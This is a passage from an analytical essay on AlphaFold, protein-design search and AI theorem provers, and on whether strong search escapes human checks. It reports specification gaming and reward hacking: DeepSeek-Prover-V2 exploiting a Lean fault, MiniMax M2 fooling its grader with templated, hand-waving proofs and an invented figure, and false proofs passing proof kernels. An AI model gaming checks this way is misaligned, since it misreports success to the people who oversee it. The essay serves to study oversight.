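AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In a common test of predicting where a small molecule sits on a protein, AlphaFold 3 was right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*).

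There is little room left to improve structure predictions for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the 2024 round, at least one entrant predicted the overall fold correctly for every target. Kryshtafovych (2025) noted in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that most methods in that round, especially the successful ones, incorporated some version of AlphaFold. The organisers (CASP, 2026) wrote that the 2024 results suggested a plateau. They listed antibodies bound to their targets, small molecules, RNA, and proteins that take several shapes among the areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded.

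Newer systems have made progress on some of these. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced in February 2026 that its drug design engine had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the pairs of proteins and small molecules least like the training data. In May, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, an open competitor. At CASP17, whose results came out in late November, a team from Nankai University and Tianjin's supercomputing centre took several first places. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team ran several prediction programs and selected among their answers.

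General-purpose models lag behind at structure prediction when they can't use specialist networks. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) gave twelve coding agents the CASP16 targets. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when a database held a similar solved structure, but scored less than half as well when it held none.

Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had dissolved the team by August 2026. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that this was "not surprising", because DeepMind had picked a problem where it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded.

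### Predicting and planning

AlphaFold is a different sort of program from AlphaGo, and arguably not a planner, though the two are often listed together as examples of powerful and harmless AI.

One reason to count AlphaFold as evidence is its results. In minutes, it predicts protein structures that take specialists months to determine. Two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million of its predictions. AlphaFold is also the product of strong optimisation, since it was trained by gradient descent on about 10 million samples. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's settings to reduce the loss. The finished program even does something like a search. Jumper and colleagues write that on very hard proteins the network "searches and rearranges"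 pieces of the structure, and for each protein they ran five trained networks and kept the answer with the highest confidence.

But none of this involves choosing outputs for their consequences. AlphaFold does not estimate what will happen after it outputs a structure. Jumper and colleagues describe the network as predicting the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. The protein's shape does not depend on that prediction, whereas an election forecast can help bring about the result it predicts. Training therefore had no way to reward influence over anybody.

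The first AlphaFold, from 2018, ran an optimisation for each prediction. *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes how its network predicted the distances between amino acids, and gradient descent then adjusted a shape to fit them. AlphaFold 2 moved almost all of that work into training and was far more accurate, so at this task a big gain in ability came with less explicit search. Someone who accepts the coupling claim has a good reply, which is that predicting shapes was never a planning task. But that also means a good deal of valuable science did not need a planner.

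AlphaFold is therefore some evidence against the universal reading, because of how it was trained, and no evidence about the world-model reading. It is more relevant to the task reading, given Yudkowsky's remark about designing protein factories with a hypothetical AlphaFold 3. The real AlphaFold 3 predicts the combined structure of a given set of molecules. It does not propose which molecules to make, so someone has to build a search around it to do that.

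People had done this with AlphaFold 2 within about a year. In *Predicting the structure of large protein complexes using AlphaFold*, Bryant, Pozzati and colleagues (2022) combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used. Their search assembled complexes of 10 to 30 chains from AlphaFold's predictions of smaller parts, and it completed 91 of 175, 30 of them very accurately. The output was still a prediction, but the same arrangement can search for new things to build. If AlphaFold is safe because it only predicts, that safety depends on how people use it.

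### Designing proteins with AlphaFold as the judge

Protein designers start with a shape or function and need a sequence for it, which is the reverse of what AlphaFold does. One method, known as hallucination, runs AlphaFold in a loop. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used it to invent rings of identical protein chains, specifying only the length of each chain and the number of chains in the ring.

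1. Start with a random sequence.
2. Change a few amino acids at random. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, a related project, the number was one to three.
3. Have AlphaFold 2 predict the structure that the new sequence would form.
4. Compute a loss, which is low if AlphaFold is confident and the predicted ring is symmetrical.
5. If the loss has fallen, keep the change. If it has risen by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), and otherwise undo it. Return to step 2.

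The constant T sets how often the search accepts a change that raises the loss. If T is 0.01, the search accepts an increase of 0.02 about one time in seven, which helps it get out of dead ends.

This is a full search, with sequences as the candidates, AlphaFold as the world model, and confidence plus symmetry as the objective. AlphaFold both predicts the result and supplies most of the score. Within a few hundred steps, the search usually found sequences that AlphaFold predicted would form neat rings unlike anything in nature.

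Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs with high confidence scores and had bacteria make them. Almost none yielded useful amounts of soluble protein. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the right number of chains and the expected internal structure. The researchers suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which AlphaFold rates highly even though they make bad proteins.

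A predictor can be very accurate and still fail in this way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one random sequence in a billion would form a good ring, and that AlphaFold wrongly gives a top score to one in ten million. AlphaFold would then almost never be wrong about a random sequence. But a search returns the sequences with top scores, and among those, false positives would outnumber good sequences by a hundred to one.

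A second network, ProteinMPNN, fixed the problem. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) trained it on natural proteins and described it in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. It takes the path of a protein's backbone and fills in amino acids that suit it, one at a time. Wicky and colleagues kept the backbones from their search but used ProteinMPNN to replace the sequences. They still filtered the results with AlphaFold, but ran it on only a few dozen sequences for each backbone, whereas the original search had run it hundreds of times, so there was much less chance of running into its errors.

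Bacteria produced 71 of the 96 redesigned proteins in large amounts. Fifty appeared to be the right size, and a more exact measurement confirmed the correct assembly for at least 21. The team tried to crystallise 19 and solved the structures of seven, which differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms. Evidently the search had found workable shapes but poor sequences for them.

ProteinMPNN also improved on designs from Rosetta, an older program that scores proteins by estimated physical energy. In one set of ring-shaped proteins, 40 per cent of Rosetta's designs were soluble and none was confirmed to assemble correctly. With ProteinMPNN's sequences, 88 per cent were soluble and about 28 per cent assembled correctly. Scoring methods other than neural networks can also mislead a search, and optimisers have found faults in game scores and physics simulators as well.

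The search that produced the failed rings got past AlphaFold's check without having a model of it. The search kept whatever scored well, and nothing in the loop represented AlphaFold's weaknesses or the people who relied on its scores. A system that cannot represent an overseer can therefore still fool one whose approval is the score. However, the search made no progress against checks outside the loop. When Wicky and colleagues ran the original sequences through a different structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, it had low confidence in most of them, and the proteins did no better when expressed in bacteria.

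### Proteins that AlphaFold has not seen

A search depends on its world model being right about unfamiliar cases, and there is good reason to doubt that AlphaFold's accuracy on natural proteins extends to altered ones. Masters and colleagues tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs. They took a human enzyme that holds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and changed every amino acid touching the ATP. In one version they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what held the ATP in place. All four programs still put the ATP in the same position. In another version they filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine, which should have left no room. Some programs moved the ATP a little, others left it where it was, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

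That enzyme was in the training data, so the programs might have memorized it, but three of the four did much the same with a protein that was not in the data. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. When it had predicted the original structure correctly, it left the small molecule in place more than half the time after they destroyed the binding site, whichever method they used.

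The expected answers in these tests came from chemical principles. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) had stronger evidence for part of its study, which used 15 proteins that experiments had shown to switch to a different fold after particular mutations. AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the old fold. Feldman and colleagues also replaced up to 40 per cent of the amino acids in 200 other proteins with deliberately disruptive ones, and on average the predicted fold of single-chain proteins stayed the same. With 20 per cent replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was still just above the usual threshold for high confidence.

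So AlphaFold 3 seems to recognise families of proteins more than it works out forces. This may hardly matter to a biologist studying a natural protein. It matters more to a designer, because a model whose output barely changes in response to ruinous changes cannot steer a search away from them. (The failed rings came from AlphaFold 2, which may not have had quite the same fault.) As with KataGo's weakness against ring attacks, excellent results on ordinary cases concealed very bad ones elsewhere.

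This should not reassure us for long. A planner with a poor world model makes plans that fail, but better models are arriving. In August 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that its Claude models had designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) quotes figures from the testing company showing that 354 of 1,320 designs bound. Wilke's follow-up two days later, *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem, but maybe bi[o]hub has*, attributed the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, the predictor that scored the designs.

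The Claude campaign also changed who did the planning. Specialist programs such as ProteinMPNN produced the designs, as Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, but Claude, a general-purpose model, ran those programs. Pinching (2026), in *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms*, says that no human had any input into a design decision. That is true only in a narrow sense, because people at Anthropic had written a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) that prescribed ESMFold2 and explained which tools to use and which scores to trust. Even so, Claude can read and write about people, so AlphaFold's inability to represent an overseer guarantees nothing about Claude. Specialist programs may also be becoming less necessary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*,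 from November 2026, reports designs that OpenAI's models produced by reasoning and writing code, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets.

### What a laboratory test can settle

Dauparas and colleagues call experiment "the ultimate test" of a design method. Its great advantage is that a protein's behaviour, such as whether it dissolves, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on a confidence score. Calculation is a poor substitute. Zheng found that Rosetta and a traditional physics model barely beat random guessing at picking the better of two predictions by the same agent.

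Testing whether a protein binds has become fairly cheap. Proteinbase's *Anthropic × Adaptyv Protein Design Competition* advertised over $1 million of laboratory work for more than 5,000 designs, or roughly $200 each. Horsman guesses that Anthropic's campaign cost more than $100,000 to test, on top of 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips. Time is the greater constraint. Claude produced working binders in days, while specialists need weeks or months, and Pinching reports that the bottleneck is now in the laboratory. Determining a full structure takes far longer than a binding test and may fail, as it did for the 12 ring designs that Wicky and colleagues tried to crystallise.

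This slowness also protects the laboratory test. A search can run AlphaFold hundreds of times for one design, but experiments are too slow to run that often, so the search is unlikely to find a protein that passes the laboratory test for the wrong reason. The protection would weaken if automated laboratories made experiments part of the search.

A laboratory test gives evidence only about the property it measures. Of the 71 redesigned ring proteins that bacteria made well, 67 passed a test of whether they contained roughly the right mix of coils and sheets, but far fewer were confirmed to assemble correctly. With only the first test, nearly all of them would have seemed successful. Failures can also mislead, as when the 150 original designs failed almost completely, which hid the fact that many of the underlying shapes were good. A binding test shows that a protein sticks to its target under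 the test's conditions, not that it would be a safe and effective drug.

A Go program can try a move in simulation, and a checker can go through a proof stored in a file, but someone has to make a protein before testing it. This is harmless for a binder in a test tube, but the first test of Yudkowsky's self-replicating nanomachines might cause an accident.

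## Theorem provers and the proof checkers that grade them

Testing a proof, unlike testing a protein, requires only a computer, if the proof is written in a language the computer can check. AI theorem provers increasingly use Lean, a language created by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura. A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

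### A proof in one line

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

P and Q stand for any two claims, and ∧ means "and". The second pair of brackets introduces h, an assumed proof that P and Q are both true. The conclusion is Q ∧ P. The proof, which comes after ":=", puts the second half of h, which proves Q, before the first half, which proves P. If the writer had forgotten to swap the halves, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because it would have had a proof of P where a proof of Q was needed.

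Proof checking in Lean works like type checking in ordinary programming languages, which stops a programmer from putting text where a number belongs. *AIProver* (2026) explains that in Lean a theorem is a type and a proof is a term (roughly, a value) of that type. The kernel only has to confirm that each piece has the type its place requires, so it can check a proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

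Hardly anyone writes long proofs this way. People and AI systems mostly write tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". Lean's front end, which is much larger than the kernel, turns these into a term for the kernel. A tactic can contain mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. A writer who gets stuck can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will process the rest of the file but warn that the proof is incomplete.

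### How AlphaProof searches

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the learning algorithm from AlphaZero. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. The position is what AlphaProof still has to prove, the moves are tactics, and Lean computes the new position after each move.

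AlphaZero could generate its own practice games, but a prover needs problems to practise on, and people have written relatively little mathematics in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal problems, which would mean dozens of versions of each original. Many of the translations were presumably wrong, but that did little harm in training because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement it gets, and it can practise on a mistranslated problem too.

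The search builds a tree, as AlphaGo's does, in which each node is an unfinished proof. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on both MuZero and AlphaProof, describes one important difference, which is that some tactics split a task into several parts that must all be proved. For example, to prove by induction that a formula holds for every whole number, one has to show that it holds for 0 and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. The search therefore gives such a node the value of its hardest part. The program has to plan for that part much as a Go program plans for its opponent's best reply, even though a proof has no opponent.

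When AlphaProof finds a proof that Lean verifies, training reinforces the choices that led to it, and the improved model can then solve harder problems. People don't have to grade the attempts or write example solutions. For a difficult problem, AlphaProof also generates variations and trains only on those and the original until it finds a full proof.

DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the six problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

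Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, and a prover needs a candidate answer before it can try to prove that answer correct. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a commenter quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidates. Gemini could guess freely because an answer counted only if AlphaProof proved it correct.

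### A check that ignores the author

AlphaProof matters to the argument about oversight because of how people can check its work. Its silver medal looks modest in 2026, when general-purpose models prove research theorems.

AlphaGo's world model contained no people, so it had nobody to evade. AlphaProof has much of the same protection, since its search tree contains only unfinished proofs. Its protection is less complete because it started from a language model, which may have learned something about people from its training text. A second protection would remain even if this one failed.

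To convince people of a false theorem, a prover far better than any mathematician could write an argument too long to follow but elegant enough that nobody doubts it. A sound kernel would still reject the proof, because no term of the right type exists. In the toy calculation, the discreet plan won because concealment made a stop less likely. Concealment has no such benefit against a perfect checker, which rejects every bad proof however well the flaw is hidden.

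This is why theorem proving is the strongest case for safe superhuman search. People can trust a valid proof without understanding it and without a theory of the prover's goals or of what it can represent. The world-model reading could still be true, since it concerns what a capable planner will attempt, but people could use such a planner's proofs anyway.

Three conditions have to hold. The checking software must have no faults that a prover can find, the formal statement must express what people meant, and the prover must be unable to affect anything except by submitting a proof. Lean files can violate the last condition because they can contain small programs that run while Lean processes them. In its release notes of 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) acknowledged that a malicious program of this kind can use blunt methods to get a bad proof accepted, and recommended a separate tool called comparator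 for proofs whose author may be dishonest.

### A prover that exploited a fault in Lean

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The smaller version, 7B, had learned to use a fault in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that under certain conditions one tactic could report success, without the usual warning about a gap, even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel. At least three proofs that DeepSeek had claimed relied on this fault. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

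Lean's front end had failed to give the kernel a theorem to check, and the people evaluating the model had treated the absence of an error message as a proof. The kernel had not accepted anything false. It reports errors only in what it receives, so it reports none for a theorem that Lean drops. Jason Rute made this point in the Lean forum discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?*, which GasStationManager (2025) started.

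In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how often this happened. They ran the 7B model on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, and checked which assumptions each apparently successful proof depended on. With 32 attempts per problem, they threw out 4 proofs found by plain sampling and 11 found by tree search. With 128 attempts, they threw out 8 and 19. They do not attribute the difference between the methods to tree search, but both methods produced more false successes with more attempts.

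It is unclear whether the model was aiming at the fault. Rute pointed out that nobody in the discussion had seen its reasoning, and that the step might have seemed legitimate to the model. One of the affected proofs fits that suggestion, because GasStationManager found that the faulty step came in an attempt to prove a true and well-known inequality, though the attempt should have failed. Training can produce such a habit without any intention on the model's part. Any proof that passes the checker is rewarded, so a style of proof that sometimes triggers the fault becomes more common. Similarly, a search found protein sequences that AlphaFold wrongly rated highly. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

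GasStationManager worried that training of this kind encourages models to break the checker and leaves developers unaware when one succeeds. One remedy would be to mix false statements into the training problems as canaries, so that any accepted proof of one exposes a fault in the checker. But GasStationManager also warned that if developers discard every model the canaries catch, the remaining models may be ones that exploit the fault only on other problems.

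Another idea was to have a second model read the proofs. GasStationManager gave one of the bad proofs to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean, and both found the faulty step. Both also rejected a valid proof of a different theorem because they could not follow its chain of tactics.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The DeepSeek incident did not damage the kernel's reputation, but the kernel itself failed a year later. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independent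 kernel that Chris Bailey wrote to check Lean proofs.

In a postmortem quoted at length by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. By putting something ill-formed in that part, a user could prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method could have proved either the Collatz conjecture or its negation. The front end does make the missing check, so only a program that passed definitions straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. De Moura describes it as a mistake in the code, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

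Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported. The fix for nanoda came out a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar's proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the older version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

#### Did anyone go looking for the bug?

The proof had to exploit two unrelated faults to pass both kernels, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so a person or a model probably built it to do so. In the release notes for the repair, Lean (2026) credited Kumar with discovering the bug and wrote that Kumar had "demonstrated" how a proof could exploit both faults at once, which suggests that Kumar knew what the proof was doing. It is unclear whether Kumar had asked a model to look for a flaw, or had asked it to settle the conjecture and then noticed how it had done so.

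According to the postmortem, Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found so close together, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that the timing reflected models becoming strong enough to find this bug.

Whether the incident supports the coupling claim depends on what Kumar asked the model to do. If Kumar directed it to find holes in Lean, the incident is an example of people testing software with AI. If Kumar asked only about the Collatz conjecture and the model put together a proof that would get past two checkers, it would be a striking example of a planner working around oversight. Without a record of the request, nobody should count it as the second kind.

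The origin of another false proof is better documented. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof of that theorem as correct. The security company found the fault, which lay outside the kernel, while trying out OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for code review. In July, Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with help from the same family of models. Lean is not unusually fragile. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had bugs that let false theorems through.

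#### Independent kernels and quick repairs

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day.

The repairs to KataGo, by contrast, kept failing against new attacks. Nobody can point to the faulty line in a neural network, but a kernel is ordinary code, so once the developers knew which check was missing, they could add it and close the gap for every proof. People can also run old proofs through the repaired kernel to catch false theorems that the faulty one accepted. This helps mathematicians more than it helps a lab that used the faulty kernel to reward a model in training, since the model may already have learned to exploit the fault.

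Independent kernels are meant to catch such faults, because when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) listed four kernels: the official one, nanoda, nanobruijn, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another to a public site.

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one flawed proof in ten thousand. If their faults are unrelated, both will accept only one in a hundred million. This is excellent protection against accidental mistakes, but weaker against a search rewarded for passing both kernels, because such a search looks for exactly those rare proofs. Kernels also share faults when they share ideas. Lean4lean had the July bug too, because its handling of those definitions was ported from the official kernel.

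Comparator, the tool for catching dishonest proofs, did not stop Kumar's trick either. The release notes advised people handling such proofs to install the latest versions of both nanoda and Lean. According to the postmortem, checking with both still works, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a flawless kernel would guarantee only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches what its author meant. Recent audits suggest that such mismatches are far more common than kernel errors.

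Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions of five problem collections that researchers use to test provers. Together, the versions contain about 10,000 problems, counting duplicates. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be false alarms, but 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of the 398 involved unproved assumptions in one collection, ProverBench.

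Some translation errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the equation (n − 1) + 1 = n is false when n is 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets these rules can turn a true theorem into a false one, or a hard one into an easy one, and the result will look right.

Other errors are ordinary slips. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the equality cases. An earlier version of one CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions. Since a contradiction implies anything, a prover could have "solved" the problem without doing the intended mathematics, and the kernel would have correctly accepted the proof.

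A prover can expose such an error before people notice it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved number 124 in a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle proved the formal statement it was given, but that statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A system that looks for any proof it can find will succeed more often on statements that a mistake has made easy, so misstated problems will make up a larger share of its successes than of the problems it started with.

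*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, checked proofs and statements separately. The 635 proofs it examined, produced by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover for a standard collection of competition problems called miniF2F, all passed a kernel-level audit. Eleven of Kimina's also relied on Lean's compiler, which is a much larger piece of software than the kernel. (Ammanamanchi and colleagues list one miniF2F proof among those that used the old fault, so the audited set may have been corrected.) *ProofGate* also compared DeepSeek's test statements with the original problems. An automatic score marked 15.2 per cent as misaligned, close to the rate that human experts had found in other work. The proofs on this benchmark were therefore sound, but roughly one in seven may have proved something other than the intended theorem.

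Faulty problem statements can also make a prover look worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven faults that made them impossible to solve as written, and corrected them by hand. Of two provers that had solved none of the originals, one then solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two.

Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statements with the intended ones. This is much less work than reading the proofs, because a theorem that takes thousands of lines to prove may take only a few to state. But those few lines can depend on long definitions, and a mistake in a definition is easy to miss. Language models help only partly. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may do better, though people would still have to decide how far to trust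 the models' judgement of what a statement means.

Oversight depends partly on who writes the statement to be proved. DeepMind had people translate the Olympiad problems into formal statements, so AlphaProof did not determine what would count as success. If the same AI writes both the statement and the proof, it could give people a valid proof of a theorem that only resembles the one they asked for, and the proof checker would accept it. Formal claims about physical systems are even harder to get right, because people must also describe the system correctly.

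### When a language model grades the proof

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. A developer training a model on such proofs needs a grader that can read them, and for a large training run that means another language model. The Chinese company MiniMax tried this with its M2 model and found that the model's rising scores were misleading. In June 2026 it described the episode in a technical report, *MaxProof* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), and in a longer blog post.

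The most telling evidence is an audit by a human expert. The figures come second-hand from *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the report. MiniMax gave the expert thirty proofs that the grader had scored at 0.99 out of 1 on average. Only 17 per cent, or about five, were correct. A third were plainly wrong, and the rest presumably fell somewhere in between.

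The blog post, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, gives a figure that looks milder. MiniMax compared the training grades with those of an independent scorer and counted the proofs that got at least 0.7 from the grader but no more than 0.3 from the scorer. Their share rose from about 2.9 per cent to 8.0 per cent during training. This is compatible with the expert's result, because the 8 per cent is a share of all the proofs and leaves out the doubtful ones in the middle, while the expert saw only proofs with nearly perfect marks. Once a model has trained against a grader for long enough, the grader's mistakes are concentrated among those high-scoring proofs.

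MiniMax could see how the model had exploited the grader. Its written proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and between 70 and 80 per cent came to use the same template of numbered steps and a section headed "Verification". At the hardest points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" in place of an argument. The podcast describes a problem about covering a grid with tiles whose shape was given in a figure missing from the prompt. The model made up a shape, solved the problem for that shape, and got full marks.

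MiniMax describes a slow drift in style during training, which looks more like selection than planning. According to the podcast, the team read the outputs closely only after hundreds of rounds. Until then, they had a rising curve and no easy way to tell that it reflected longer proofs rather than better ones.

MiniMax built a much stricter grading system for its next model, M3. Simple rules first remove abnormal answers, and then a model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format to reduce the influence of presentation. Three differently configured graders score the result, and only the lowest score counts. If each grader wrongly passed one bad proof in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would pass only one bad proof in a thousand. But if each also wrongly failed one good proof in ten, the system would reject 27 per cent of the good ones. MiniMax accepts this kind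 of loss because rejecting a good proof wastes one attempt, whereas accepting a bad proof trains the model to write more like it.

The stricter approach seems to have worked. M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 on those of the 2026 US olympiad, using a search that generates many proofs, repairs them and selects among them. According to the podcast, human experts who reviewed the twelve submitted solutions found none that the graders had wrongly passed. Language-model graders can evidently be much better than the one M2 learned to fool. But their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because such models learn from much the same text, and a proof that exploits a weakness all three share would still get full marks.

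## General-purpose models that prove theorems

AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 do little besides write Lean proofs. General-purpose models, which can also write software or run a protein-design campaign, proved the most famous theorems of 2026. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could be superhuman at mathematics and little else.

### What Ngo and Yudkowsky expected

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate, Ngo described an AI that learns only from theorems, perhaps with one program setting problems for another to solve. He thought it could become far better than people at proofs "without having goals about real-world outcomes". Yudkowsky replied that Ngo saw the two as separate because he didn't know what proving theorems takes. He said that anyone who did know would find it more plausible that "proving math theorems would generalize to chipping handaxes and manipulating humans".

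Yudkowsky did allow for a superhuman prover without such general skill. It would be a "shallow mind" that memorised a vast number of proof patterns through self-play and made up for its lack of understanding with very deep search. AlphaZero also relies on self-play and search, and AlphaProof came fairly close to this design. Yudkowsky suggested that such a prover might prove the abc conjecture in number theory, but he wasn't sure.

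Ngo imagined a more ambitious AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understands nothing else. This made Yudkowsky uneasy. He guessed that a system with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

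The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out smooth could, according to these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

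OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can speed up without limit. The fluid begins at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and grows long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks, although its total energy stays finite. No real fluid can do this, so the proof identifies a situation in which the equations stop describing real fluids.

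The prover was an internal OpenAI model that had been in training only since 28 August and was much more capable than the company's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

People made most of the large decisions about where to look. They told some groups of agents to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can blow up. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with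 other groups, and they switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The agents finished the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

OpenAI says it kept the same "monitoring and isolation" as in all its evaluations of frontier models. The agents on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to read them all. So the monitoring must have been largely automatic, and people have to rely on it to know how the agents behaved. They can know that the theorem is true without it, because Lean checked every step of the proof.

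### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

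The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the usual method takes 10¹² operations, an exponent of 9/4 means 10⁹, and an exponent of 2 would have meant 10⁸. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI showed in October that methods can reach 9/4, and on 24 November that none can do better. Even without counting additions, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for 10,000 rows.

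The November proof shows by contradiction that no method has an exponent below 9/4. If one did, it could be used repeatedly to compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would make these networks smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem.

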